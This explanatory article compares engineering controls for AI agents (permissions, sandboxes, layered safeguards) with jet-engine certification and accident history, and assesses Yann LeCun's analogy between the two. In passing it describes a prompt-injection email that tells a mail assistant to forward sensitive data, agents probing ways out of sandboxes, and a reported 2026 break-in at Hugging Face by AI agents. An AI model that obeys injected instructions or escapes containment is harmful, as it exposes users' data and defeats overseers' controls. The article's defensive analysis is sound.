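# Making AI safe by engineering: containment, constraints and the comparison with jet engines

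## What it means to make AI safe by engineering

Making AI safe by engineering means treating an AI model as a hazardous component and building safeguards into the system around it, such as limits on its permissions and on the networks it can reach. The approach comes from safety engineering. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) dates that discipline to around 1950, when space flight and some military systems needed it. It has since spread to aircraft, reactors and hospital equipment. Some engineers and AI researchers now think it can also manage dangerous AI capabilities, and that training a model to behave well is not enough.

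In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) write that AI safety is increasingly seen as a branch of safety engineering, a trend they regret. They think any research that aims to reduce harm from AI belongs to the field, including work on bias and privacy, and they see no good reason to define it more narrowly.

### A refusal and a missing permission

Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, work on its customer database. The agent receives a message instructing it to delete everything. In one design, the developer has trained the model to decline such requests, and it declines. In another, the model has no such training and sends the delete command, but its account doesn't have permission to delete, so the database returns an error.

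The data survive either way. The trained model protects them by *refusal*, a model's trained habit of declining harmful requests. The restricted account is an *engineering control*, a safeguard built into the system around a hazard. Such a safeguard works even if the hazardous part behaves badly.

Training only changes how probable a given reply is, so the model can still produce the delete command, and an odd phrasing, a misreading or an instruction hidden in a file may bring it out. The restricted account blocks the command in all these cases, because the database checks only the account's rights. Du, Yin and colleagues, who run agents on X-ray instruments at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, reason the same way about written instructions in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026). The model may misinterpret or misapply a limit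 described in a prompt, so they would treat the agent as a fallible operator and put the limits on motor travel, exposure and command rate into firmware or control software. They also suggest placing a gateway between the agent's computer and the instruments, where no change to the agent's code can lift its restrictions. The gateway lets the agent read a named set of values and write only to the channels that its task requires.

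Companies can easily mistake a tool's usual behavior for such a boundary. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a guide from the open software-security project OWASP, gives the example of a tool that should only read data but connects to the database with an identity that can also update, insert and delete it. The guide advises letting the database or service that receives the command decide what an agent may do, and never leaving that decision to the language model.

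Permissions can also block legitimate actions. For example, an agent without delete rights cannot delete a customer's records when the customer closes an account. Somebody then has to either approve the deletion by hand, as OWASP recommends for high-impact actions, or widen the permission and accept more risk. The person who sets the permission can also get it wrong.

*Alignment* is broader than refusal. It is the degree to which an AI system's own aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, but also allows for the intentions of users or society. A well-aligned agent might still wipe the database if an authorised administrator asked for it by mistake. Khlaaf (2023) makes this a general criticism of the AI field in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based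 Systems*. She argues that alignment is a requirement for what the system should do, while safety concerns the harm that can follow even when the system does exactly that.

### Hazards, limits and layers

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a wrong dosage rate on a syringe pump, which is a hazard even before any patient is harmed. In the database example, the hazard is a live connection with delete rights, held by an agent that may misread a request. The harm is the loss of the records, and the risk combines how likely that loss is with how bad it would be.

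The hazards an analyst finds depend on the *system boundary*, the line between what the analysis covers and what it treats as surroundings. If the boundary contains only the model, training is the only safeguard inside it, but if it also includes the tools, accounts and staff, the missing permission counts as a safeguard too. Safety engineers generally prefer the wider boundary. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that system safety engineering concentrates on how the parts interact, because accidents can have more complex causes than a broken component.

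Safety engineers also want to know where and how people will use a machine. A system's *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions under which it should work and for which its makers argue it is safe. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions include road layout, speed limits and weather. Khlaaf points out that a car fit for a highway on a clear day may be unfit for city streets or a storm. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Both ideas are hard to apply to a *general-purpose system*, an AI system with no fixed list of tasks, inputs or settings. Khlaaf calls evaluating such models intractable for this reason and would assess each intended use separately, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

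*Defence in depth* means using several safeguards in series, so that harm requires all of them to fail. Suppose a model fails to refuse one dangerous request in a hundred, and a filter behind it also misses one in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail on one dangerous request in ten thousand (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). But if the same odd phrasing defeats both, the combined failure rate may be as high as one in a hundred. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and their standard examples are a flood or a loss of cooling that disables several parts at once. McDermid and colleagues suggest using related ideas to judge how strong AI guardrails are. Their suggestion is persuasive when the second layer is another AI model, because two models with similar training may misread the same sentence.

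The remaining terms concern how far a failure can spread. *Containment* means keeping the effects of a failure, or the actions of an AI system, inside a set boundary. *Least privilege* means giving each part of a system only the access its task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls for an agent's access to change as its task changes, instead of staying as the operator set it at deployment.

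A *sandbox* is a restricted computing environment in which untrusted software runs with limited access to files, networks and other programs. Du and colleagues describe one in which the agent can read its input data but write only to scratch and output folders. An *air gap* is stricter because it physically separates a computer from outside networks. It suits few current agents because they usually call a model in a distant data centre. The operator would have to run the model inside the air gap instead.

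The *blast radius* is the most damage a failure could do, given the access the failing part has. Removing an agent's permission to delete data makes the blast radius smaller but does not bring it to zero, since an agent that can read every customer record can also leak them all.

### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers combine safeguards and also rank them. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from the CDC, the US public health agency, lists the usual order for workplaces, starting with the level that is generally most effective.

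| Level | In a workplace | Carried over to the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using the toxic chemical | Give the agent no connection to the database |
| Substitution | Use plant-based ink in place of solvent-based ink | Let the agent work on a copy |
| Engineering controls | Barriers, ventilation | An account without the right to delete |
| Administrative controls | Training, job rotation | A trained refusal, or a written instruction not to delete |
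| Personal protective equipment | Gloves, respirators | Backups that soften the loss |

Elimination, substitution and engineering controls rank above administrative controls and protective equipment because they work without much human interaction. Worker training and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. An AI model's refusals come from its training and belong with the administrative controls.

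A permission that the database enforces is closer to an engineering control, such as a locked guard on a machine, than to an administrative one. It meets CDC's criteria for a good engineering control because users cannot interfere with it and it requires almost no input from them. CDC does count limiting access to hazardous areas as administrative, but a rule about who may enter a room works only while people obey it.

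The comparison is weaker in one respect: workshop training changes only the worker, not the chemical, whereas a model is both worker and chemical. If training could permanently remove a dangerous capability, it would belong in the top row. Filtering weapons-related material out of the training data comes close, and the *Singapore Consensus* rates curating and filtering training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a model after its release. Refusal ranks low because the capability remains and safety depends on the model declining every time.

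### Accidents and opponents

How good a safeguard must be depends on what it has to withstand. *Safety*, in the narrow sense, is protection against accidents, while *security* is protection against an opponent who looks for weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues use *safety* more broadly, to include protection against malicious misuse. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) argue in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* for keeping safety and security apart, and illustrate the difference with a message.

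Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number S = CRC(*m*) that anyone can compute from the text. Bob computes the checksum again from what he receives, and if the two numbers differ, he knows that noise has corrupted the message. This works well against noise but gives no protection against Eve, who can change the message, compute a new checksum and send both without Bob noticing. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold.

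Jet engine safety deals with accidents rather than attacks. Where a broken fan blade hits the casing doesn't depend on where the casing is thinnest, and engineers can measure how often parts fail and design for that rate. Software failures, as Khlaaf explains, are systematic, meaning that they come from faults in the design, which a spare part can't fix. An AI agent may also search for ways around an obstacle to its task, and one of these may go through a hole in the sandbox. By Lin and colleagues' definitions this is still a safety problem, since nobody is attacking the system. But the designer has to prepare as if for an attack, because the agent might quickly find a gap that random faults would hit only once in a million runs.

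Agents also face deliberate attacks. OWASP describes an assistant that summarises a user's mail and receives a message with hidden instructions to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The malicious intent comes from an outsider, who exploits the assistant's access to the mailbox. A mail tool that can read but not send would prevent the forwarding, however the model responded to the message.

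So the dispute over jet engines is largely about whether an AI agent fails like a part or behaves like Eve. The methods that made engines safe have a good chance of working if it fails like a part, but if it behaves like Eve, some of them will fail as the checksum does against her.

### Three claims to judge separately

People who favour the engineering approach tend to make three claims together, but some could be true and others false. Someone could easily accept that safety depends on the whole system and still doubt that any sandbox will hold a very capable agent.

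The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that safety belongs to the whole system and not to the model. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and their best example is the phishing email, which reads like any other email. What makes it malicious is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails. They allow exceptions, such as AI-made child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures do belong at the level of the model, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not call alignment useless. O'Keefe's point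 seems strongest for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot control the system that a user builds around the model.

Some writers also claim that containment can hold dangerous capabilities. Jeffrey Snover gives the purest version in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, arguing that if a system can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", it does not matter how intelligent the model inside is. That is true, but people want agents because their outputs are not so limited. Sancho (2026), a researcher at the security company TrendAI, applies the claim to agents in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, and treats the 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a reason to improve containment rather than abandon it. The *Singapore Consensus* is more doubtful. It describes AI behaviour that undermines control as already a major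 challenge for safety testing, and calls for research on alignment and control together.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, argues that AI will become safe by gradual refinement, as earlier machines such as the jet engine did. Korzekwa (2023) doubts this in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, and thinks that many proposals for regulation don't address what creating powerful AI safely would involve. The record of safety engineering gives LeCun some support. McDermid and colleagues note that the discipline coped with composite materials in aircraft and computer-based decision support in hospitals, but add that it is struggling to adapt fast enough to AI vision in self-driving cars. Khlaaf suggests that AI might be harder to make safe because engineers gain confidence in ordinary software by analysing its design, and the design of a machine-learning model determines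 how the model learns but not what it will learn.

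## How jet engines were made safe

Yann LeCun and others compare AI with jet engines because jet engines were dangerous and became safe over decades of design, testing and repair. In a turbofan, the type of jet engine on most airliners, a large fan at the front pulls in air. Part of the air goes through a compressor and burns with fuel, and the hot gas turns a turbine, which drives the fan and the compressor through shafts. The fan, compressor and turbine all have blades set in the rims of spinning metal discs. If a blade breaks off, it hits the casing at high speed, and pieces of a burst disc can go through a wing.

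Many of the safety rules, including those on birds, followed accidents. *Turbine Engine Bird Ingestion Standards*, a chart from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists the first standard in 1965, five years after an Electra airliner crashed at Boston. The FAA revised the standards in 1968, 1974, 2000 and 2007. The chart also marks accidents to a DC-10 at New York's JFK airport in 1975 and to an A320 that came down in the Hudson River in 2009. The FAA's *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023) added a test of a bird entering the engine's core during a climb.

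Manufacturers also pooled their records of engine problems. According to the FAA, an industry association sorted engine events from 1982 to 1991 by cause and how dangerous they were, and later updated the figures for burst engines to measure progress. Another FAA report covers 2001 to 2012 and gives rates per 100 million departures.

Engines still stop in flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Engines (CS-E)* (2025) treats a complete loss of power in one engine as something to expect in service, and the aircraft should stay under control when it happens. Certification concentrates on the rarer failures that endanger the aircraft.

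### The safety analysis

The maker of a new engine must first work out the consequences of every failure it can reasonably expect. The US rule is 14 CFR 33.75, which the FAA's *Airworthiness Standards* (2007) rewrote to match the European rule, CS-E 510. Both rules sort the consequences into three classes.

| Engine effect | Examples | Highest permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Loss of thrust and nothing worse | No numerical limit |
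| Major | A fire that the crew can put out, vibration that causes the crew discomfort | 1 in 100,000 engine flight hours (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | An uncontrolled fire, high-energy debris leaving the engine | 1 in 10 million engine flight hours (10⁻⁷) |

The US text gives probability ranges of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ for major effects and 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for hazardous ones, while the European text gives only the upper end of each range. The seven hazardous effects are fire, debris, cabin air toxic enough to incapacitate people, strong thrust in the direction opposite to the pilot's command, an engine that falls off its mount, a lost propeller, and an engine that cannot be shut down.

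EASA applies the limit to each hazardous effect separately. To find the rate of uncontrolled fires, for example, the maker adds the probabilities of all the failures that could lead to one. Estimates for single failures are often too rough to add, so both regulators also let the maker show instead that no individual failure leads to a hazardous effect more than once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). This simpler test gives the same protection as long as no more than about ten different failures lead to the same effect.

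The 10⁻⁷ limit matches the general aim for whole aircraft, which the International Federation of Airworthiness describes as less than one accident in ten million hours from all systems together. A typical large aircraft might have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed one occurrence in a billion hours (10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹). However, EASA's rules for large aeroplanes (2022) make a major exception to this numerical requirement for the effects of an uncontained rotor failure, in which pieces of a spinning part escape from the engine. The FAA has not specifically required aeroplane designs to contain a broken rotor, but it offers designers guidance on limiting the damage.

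### The blade and bird tests

The maker must also break an engine on purpose. The FAA's *§ 33.94 Blade containment and rotor unbalance tests* requires engineers to run the engine at its maximum permitted speed and make the most critical fan or compressor blade fail at its root. If the blades and disc form a single piece, at least 80 per cent of the blade must come off. The engine must then run for at least 15 seconds, unless the damage stops it sooner, and contain the damage without catching fire or breaking its mounts. This running time matters because a rotor with a missing blade is badly out of balance and shakes the parts around it.

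The rule requires a second test with a turbine blade. According to the text on RisingUp, an aviation website, the maker may replace whichever test unbalances the rotor less with analysis based on rig tests, component tests or service experience. The casing is a clear example of an engineering control.

The bird test requirements increase with the size of the engine's inlet. The table gives those for the largest engines, which have an inlet of at least 4.5 square metres. These requirements come from eCFR's *§ 33.76 Bird ingestion*, the US government's online text of the rule.

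| Test | Birds | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Large single bird | One of 3.65 kg at 200 knots | The engine may stop, but without any hazardous effect |
| Large flocking bird | One of 2.5 kg at 200 knots | Keeps at least half its take-off thrust, then completes a 20-minute run |
| Medium flock | Four of 1.15 kg within about a second | Loses no more than a quarter of its thrust, then runs for 20 minutes |
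| Small flock | Up to 16 of 85 g within about a second | Same as for the medium flock |
| Core, during climb | One of 1.15 kg at 261 knots | Keeps or can regain half its take-off thrust, and runs for 20 minutes |

In bird-strike tests, engineers aim the birds where they will do the most damage. In the test with a single large bird, nobody may touch the throttle for 15 seconds after the strike, so an operator's quick reactions can't make up for a weak design. The 20-minute runs step through high and low power, roughly as a crew would need to while returning to an airport. A manufacturer can skip the test with a flock of small birds if enough medium-sized birds have already passed through the rotor blades.

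### Why discs need a different method

A casing that holds a broken blade will not necessarily hold a broken disc, which is far heavier and so carries more kinetic energy. Because these energies are extremely high, EASA doesn't require casings to contain discs, and it tells makers to assume that a broken disc will escape unless they have demonstrated otherwise. Makers therefore can't rely on containment for the most dangerous failure and have to prevent discs from breaking.

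It does this mainly by limiting the disc's life. Engineers define a typical flight, from engine start through take-off and landing to shutdown, and calculate the temperature and stress throughout the disc at each stage. They check the calculations against measurements on test engines. They also load samples of the metal, or whole parts, repeatedly until cracks form. Some samples crack much sooner than others, so the engineers set the limit at the point where they would expect the weakest disc in a thousand to have developed a crack, typically defined as 0.75 millimetres long.

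Airlines must then withdraw every disc of that type at the same age. If the calculation is right, about 999 in 1,000 are withdrawn without such a crack. Makers can also estimate when the weakest disc would burst and set the limit at a fraction of that life, typically two-thirds. If the weakest disc might burst after 30,000 flights, airlines would retire all discs of that type after 20,000.

The calculation holds only if the metal is what the engineers assumed, so the European rules require a manufacturing plan and a service plan as well as the engineering plan. The maker must be able to trace a part's history. The maker must also work out how the disc would hold up with flaws introduced at the foundry, the factory or the workshop. EASA notes that discs and similar parts have failed in service because inspectors overlooked cracks or mechanics applied protective coatings wrongly.

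Neither regulator believes that anyone can sensibly estimate the chance of such a failure. Makers leave the primary failure of discs, which passengers have most reason to fear, out of the total they compare with the limit of 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. They show instead that they have followed the rules on the discs' life, manufacture and inspection.

### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 was climbing out of Singapore when a turbine disc burst in one of its four Rolls-Royce Trent 900 engines. The disc was still within its service life. The failure began in a small oil pipe, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013).

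The factory had machined the oil pipe with one wall too thin, and a fatigue crack grew there and opened in flight. Leaking oil caught fire and overheated the area around the disc (AeroInside, *Qantas A388 near Singapore on Nov 4th 2010, uncontained engine failure*, 2013). The disc came off its shaft and, with nothing left to limit its speed, accelerated until it broke apart and burst through the casing, according to the investigators' account in *ATSB finds fatigue crack on engine pipe cause of QF32 incident* (Australian Aviation, 2013). Pieces went through the wing, tore open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring (Lacagnina, *Uncontained Failure*, 2013).

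According to AVweb's *ATSB Releases Final Report On A380 Engine Failure*, the crew landed with all 469 people unhurt. Their skill contributed greatly, as did the aircraft's ability to keep flying after losing many systems at once.

The life limit on the disc gave no protection because it was set for a disc at normal speed and temperature. The inspection of the pipe should have caught the fault, but the inspector worked from manufacturing drawings instead of the design drawings and missed the defect, according to AIN's *ATSB Releases Final Report On QF32 A380 Engine Fire* (2013). Afterwards, regulators and airlines around the world tracked down other engines with badly made pipes, the ATSB reports, and Rolls-Royce changed how it deals with parts that don't match the design. The company also changed the engine's software.

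### Southwest flight 1380

On 17 April 2018 a Boeing 737 was climbing through 32,000 feet after leaving New York when one of the 24 fan blades in its left engine broke off. The blade test is meant to cover this kind of failure, but a passenger still died after a piece of the engine's outer cover struck the aircraft beside her window.

*Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization, Southwest Airlines Flight 1380*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the engine failure led to the loss of cabin pressure. The blade hit the casing and shattered, and some fragments flew forward into the air inlet. The impact also sent a wave of deformation through the casing and put load on a fitting at the bottom that joined the casing to the fan cowl, the hinged cover around the engine. The cowl cracked, its latches gave way and large pieces tore off. One latch part hit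 the fuselage near a window, which blew out, and the cabin lost pressure.

The fragments flew forward at a steeper angle than in the certification tests and did more damage to the inlet. Boeing had left the load through the fitting out of its calculations. The casing had passed its test, but according to ch-aviation, an airline news service, the tests covered only an impact at the top of the casing, the more likely place, whereas this blade struck near the six o'clock position, where the cowl is weakest.

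In August 2016, before the accident on flight 1380, another Southwest 737 with the same type of engine lost a fan blade and landed safely at Pensacola, Florida. The NTSB found that this failure, too, differed significantly from the certification tests. CFM, the engine's maker, responded with more sensitive inspections, but they came too late to catch the crack in the blade on flight 1380. That crack had probably started before an overhaul in 2012, when a dye inspection missed it. By August 2019 the new inspections had found 15 cracked blades, each on a different engine.

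NTSB (2019) recommended a stronger cowl and rules requiring engine and aircraft makers to study together every critical place a blade might strike. EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Engines (CS-E)* (2023) moved toward such rules by requiring makers to consider blades that come off at other angles and to count debris thrown forward or backward as a possible hazard. According to the new text, nobody can predict the path of such debris very well.

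Repairing existing aircraft is slow. Aviation Week's *FAA and Boeing Agree On 737NG Nacelle Retrofit Plan* lists new inlet fasteners, a support beam for the cowl and a stiffer exhaust nozzle. Airlines have until 31 July 2028, more than ten years after the accident, to make the changes (FAA, 2025).

Inspections are also still changing. *The FAA Wants to Look Deeper Into the 737NG's Fan Blades* (de Vries, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the FAA proposed extending ultrasonic checks to more of the blade root on an estimated 4,553 engines in the United States. Three weeks earlier, an engine of the same type had failed on a Ryanair flight, and debris had broken a cabin window. Investigators had not yet found the cause when the FAA published its proposal, and the agency said it had no information linking the failure to the proposal.

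### How much testing would prove the limit

Could a maker skip the analysis and simply run engines until the record proved them safe? Suppose a hazardous failure has the same small probability *p* in every hour. The chance of *n* hours without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a 95 per cent upper bound on *p*, one looks for the failure rate at which so long a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

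(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show a failure rate below one in ten million hours, a maker therefore needs about 30 million hours without a failure. One engine running day and night would take about 3,400 years, and a hundred engines would take 34. If one failure occurred, the maker would need about 47 million hours in total. To show that an individual failure meets the limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the maker would need 300 million hours without one.

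Even these figures make testing look more effective than it is, because they assume that an old engine is no more likely to fail than a new one. In fact, metal fatigue makes failure more likely as an engine ages. Thirty thousand new engines could reach the total by each running for a thousand hours without trouble, and the result would be almost no evidence about a crack that appears after ten thousand flights.

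Airlines do accumulate such hours. If each of the 4,553 American engines of the Southwest type flew 3,000 hours a year, together they would pass 30 million hours in a little over two years. But those flights would carry passengers, and the regulator has to decide before the first one.

### What fills the gap

The FAA writes in its rule that "absolute proof is not possible" at probabilities this low, so engine makers may rely on engineering judgement and past experience, together with sound design and testing. In practice, several kinds of evidence support that judgement.

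Jet engines could be made safe in large part because metal cracks in predictable ways. A sample under the right load and temperature cracks in a laboratory much as it would in an engine, so a few months of rapid loading can stand in for years of flying. Engineers can calculate where the stress in a disc is highest and test that feature. They can also track a crack's growth between inspections and choose an interval short enough to catch it. Under the existing order for the Southwest engine type, airlines first inspect a fan blade before it reaches 17,000 flight cycles, and then at least every 1,600 cycles.

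Safety margins cover part of what the calculations miss. The blade test uses the most critical blade at the highest permitted speed, and the life limit for discs is based on the weakest disc in a thousand. A maker can allow for unusual flights by assuming that every flight is as hard on the disc as the worst one. These margins make the engine heavier or its parts costlier to replace, but engineers can know that they err on the side of safety without knowing the exact failure rate.

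Testing components separately reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose an engine's speed control fails once in 10,000 hours, and an independent limiter fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Together they would let the engine run too fast once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸). By the 3/*n* rule, the maker can support the first figure with 30,000 hours without a failure and the second with 30,000 successful trials, which is feasible on a test rig.

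The probabilities of the two failures can be multiplied only if the failures are independent and the limiter still works when it is needed. A limiter can break without anyone noticing, so the rules require makers to count hidden failures and to state how often the device must be checked. Independence is harder to guarantee. EASA reports that many dangerous maintenance errors arose when one crew made the same mistake on several engines during one maintenance visit, and it suggests that airlines avoid working on all of an aircraft's engines at once.

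Engineers then check the whole argument against fleet records, which can correct a disc's predicted life, reveal a batch of bad pipes or show that blades crack earlier than expected. The Southwest case suggests that these records are indispensable, because Boeing had used the best modelling tools of the 1990s and still underestimated the stresses in the cowl. It also shows their weakness, since the decisive data came from the accident itself.

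### The conditions behind the record

Jet engines suited this method because they have a *fixed function*. An engine produces thrust within limits of speed, temperature and altitude that its maker can specify in advance. Regulators could list its hazardous effects briefly, and could even specify the weight of the birds used in tests. A test at full power also covers many less demanding conditions. It did not cover what happened on Flight 1380, but engineers could close that gap because a blade can strike the casing in only a limited number of places.

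An engine also has *bounded energy*. Engineers can calculate how much energy a disc can carry at a given speed, and a burst can damage only the aircraft and whatever is below it. A manufacturing fault may affect a whole fleet, as the thin-walled pipes did, but a failure in one engine doesn't spread to engines on other aircraft, so airlines usually have time to ground or inspect the rest.

Engine parts do not plan their failures. When CFM introduced better inspections, cracks kept forming in the same part of the blade, and inspectors found more of them. The blade on flight 1380 hit the weak part of the casing by chance. If it had been able to aim for that part, a long clean record would have been poor evidence about the next flight, because the 3/*n* calculation works only if past hours are a fair sample of future ones.

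Finally, the accidents were small enough to learn from. Flight 32 killed nobody and flight 1380 killed one person, and both aircraft landed, so investigators could examine the broken parts and trace the causes. The 2016 engine failure had given the industry a chance to learn without any deaths, because the aircraft landed safely at Pensacola. Aviation could take years over each correction because most flights were safe in the meantime and a missed lesson would lead, at most, to the loss of another aircraft.

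## Yann LeCun's comparison between AI and jet engines

LeCun has used the jet engine to argue that it is too early to worry about superhuman AI and that AI will become safe through repeated refinement. More recently, he has blamed accidents caused by AI agents on bad design. He also proposes an AI planner with built-in safety limits, which he expects to be safer than today's language models. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI.

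### The statements

In June 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared asking how to make AI safe with asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, Taylor (2023) reported in *Fortune*. The first turbojets ran in 1937, so an engineer in 1930 would have had nothing to test. Kahn (2023) reported in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* that LeCun, in Paris the same week, called the fear that AI threatens humanity's existence "preposterous".

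In a post on X, LeCun moved the date back to 1920 and added that until someone has a semi-credible design for such an AI, people are discussing the sex of angels. In May 2024, after a departing OpenAI researcher called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people, LeCun replied that the field first needed a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat (Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* has the exchange).

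In a conversation recorded in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, though he thinks this will first take a few conceptual breakthroughs.

LeCun also argues that reliability comes from continuous refinement, which would hold even if the design already existed. When OpenAI set out in July 2023 to solve the alignment of superhuman AI within four years, he objected to the word "solve", writing that nobody solves the safety of turbojets, cars or rockets because they become reliable through continuous refinement. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he says that airliners took decades of fine-tuning. He thinks anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise.

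By October 2026 AI agents had caused several incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

Eleven days later, in Seoul, he argued against slowing AI development. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him as saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. This claim is bolder than any he had made before using the jet engine comparison. It is also hard to assess because it depends on the standards, and AI developers have no equivalent of the engine rules that covers everything an agent might do.

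### Is it still too early?

LeCun says it is too early to worry about superhuman AI, and he blames bad sandboxes for the trouble today's agents cause. These claims are consistent because they are about different systems. He thinks current systems are nowhere near clever enough to control humanity, so he regards an agent's escape from a sandbox as an ordinary security failure.

But the comparison with 1930 only works if there is nothing to study. Companies now use AI agents, and investigators have the agents' logs. Even if LeCun is right that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI, engineers still need to know how to contain a program that looks for ways around a barrier.

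In Seoul, LeCun said that current AI only replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. The software exception matters for containment because an agent needs software skill to escape a sandbox. A system could understand the physical world less well than a cat and still be very good at finding a misconfigured server. "Too early" therefore no longer seems right, at least for the containment of agents.

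His diagnosis of the incidents is probably correct but limited, and calling them preventable is less reassuring than it sounds. The Qantas engine failure was preventable too, since an inspector with the right drawings would have caught the thin-walled pipe. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher made the same complaint that week about the labs' poor grasp of security, and gave it as one of the main reasons AI may do great harm. If some of the richest companies in the world build insecure sandboxes, anyone who expects the next ones to be better has to explain why.

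The remark that the agents did what people asked also slightly weakens LeCun's argument. If an agent can carry out an instruction by breaking into another company, the instruction has left something out, as Khlaaf's criticism of the AI field would predict. LeCun's own research proposal is an attempt to supply what is missing.

### What refinement costs

In the post about 1920, LeCun accepted that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but said it would not wipe out humanity. TIME added an editor's note to his remarks on airliners, pointing out that trial and error in aviation killed thousands of passengers.

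LeCun's argument depends on early mistakes being small enough to survive and unfolding slowly enough to correct. He thinks they will, because AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, and he told his audience in Seoul that an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear. People who fear a rapid jump in ability reject the engine comparison mostly because they doubt that early mistakes will be so manageable. They may agree with what he says about engines and still think that AI developers won't get a second attempt after the worst failure.

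LeCun does have a good example of refinement in AI itself. In LeCun and Manyika, he describes automatic emergency braking, which uses the type of neural network he helped invent, and credits it with cutting frontal collisions by 40 per cent. (The study he cites is about rear-end crashes.) But emergency braking is more like a jet engine than an agent, because it has one job and one action, and engineers can list most of the situations in which it should brake.

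LeCun extended the comparison in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that engine makers have no separate group for turbojet safety because a better turbojet is also a safer one, and that he expects the same of AI. The history of engines only partly supports this. Reliability does sell engines, but makers run the blade and bird tests because regulators require them. A heavier casing makes an engine safer but the aircraft less efficient, so safety and efficiency can conflict.

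### Why he distrusts language models

A large language model (LLM) writes by predicting a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating the process. LeCun has given several reasons why he thinks this makes LLMs inherently unsafe.

One is that an LLM has no step where it predicts an action's result and checks it against a limit. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports LeCun's view that any system acting in the physical or digital world must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. He asks how anyone could make sure that a system without that ability acts safely.

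Developers fine-tune an LLM on questions with approved answers, but people can ask an unlimited number of questions. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says there is always a long tail of prompts outside the training set, where the model may produce nonsense. He was talking about wrong answers, but the same gap in training also affects refusals.

He also argues in his talks that errors accumulate. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* opens with his case against autoregressive models, meaning those that build each word on the words before. Suppose each word has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover. The chance that an answer of *n* words stays on course is then

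(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 per cent and 500 words, this comes to less than 1 per cent.

The formula is right but its assumptions are doubtful, because errors aren't independent and a model can often recover from one. A coding agent, for example, runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the mistake, so a longer run may end with fewer errors. LeCun accepts part of this. He says some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he no longer counts these as pure LLMs and considers the method a very primitive form of search.

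That concession weakens the contrast between LLMs and LeCun's own design. If an agent proposes several actions and another component rates them, that component could also reject the dangerous ones. His criticism applies best to a language model connected directly to tools.

He has also become less strict about fine-tuning, or at least less consistent. In a Paris talk quoted in *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, he asks for systems that are safe by design, instead of being made safe by fine-tuning, as LLMs are. But when he argued against a slowdown in Seoul, he relied on fine-tuning as a safeguard, saying that developers can use it to stop LLMs from giving dangerous answers.

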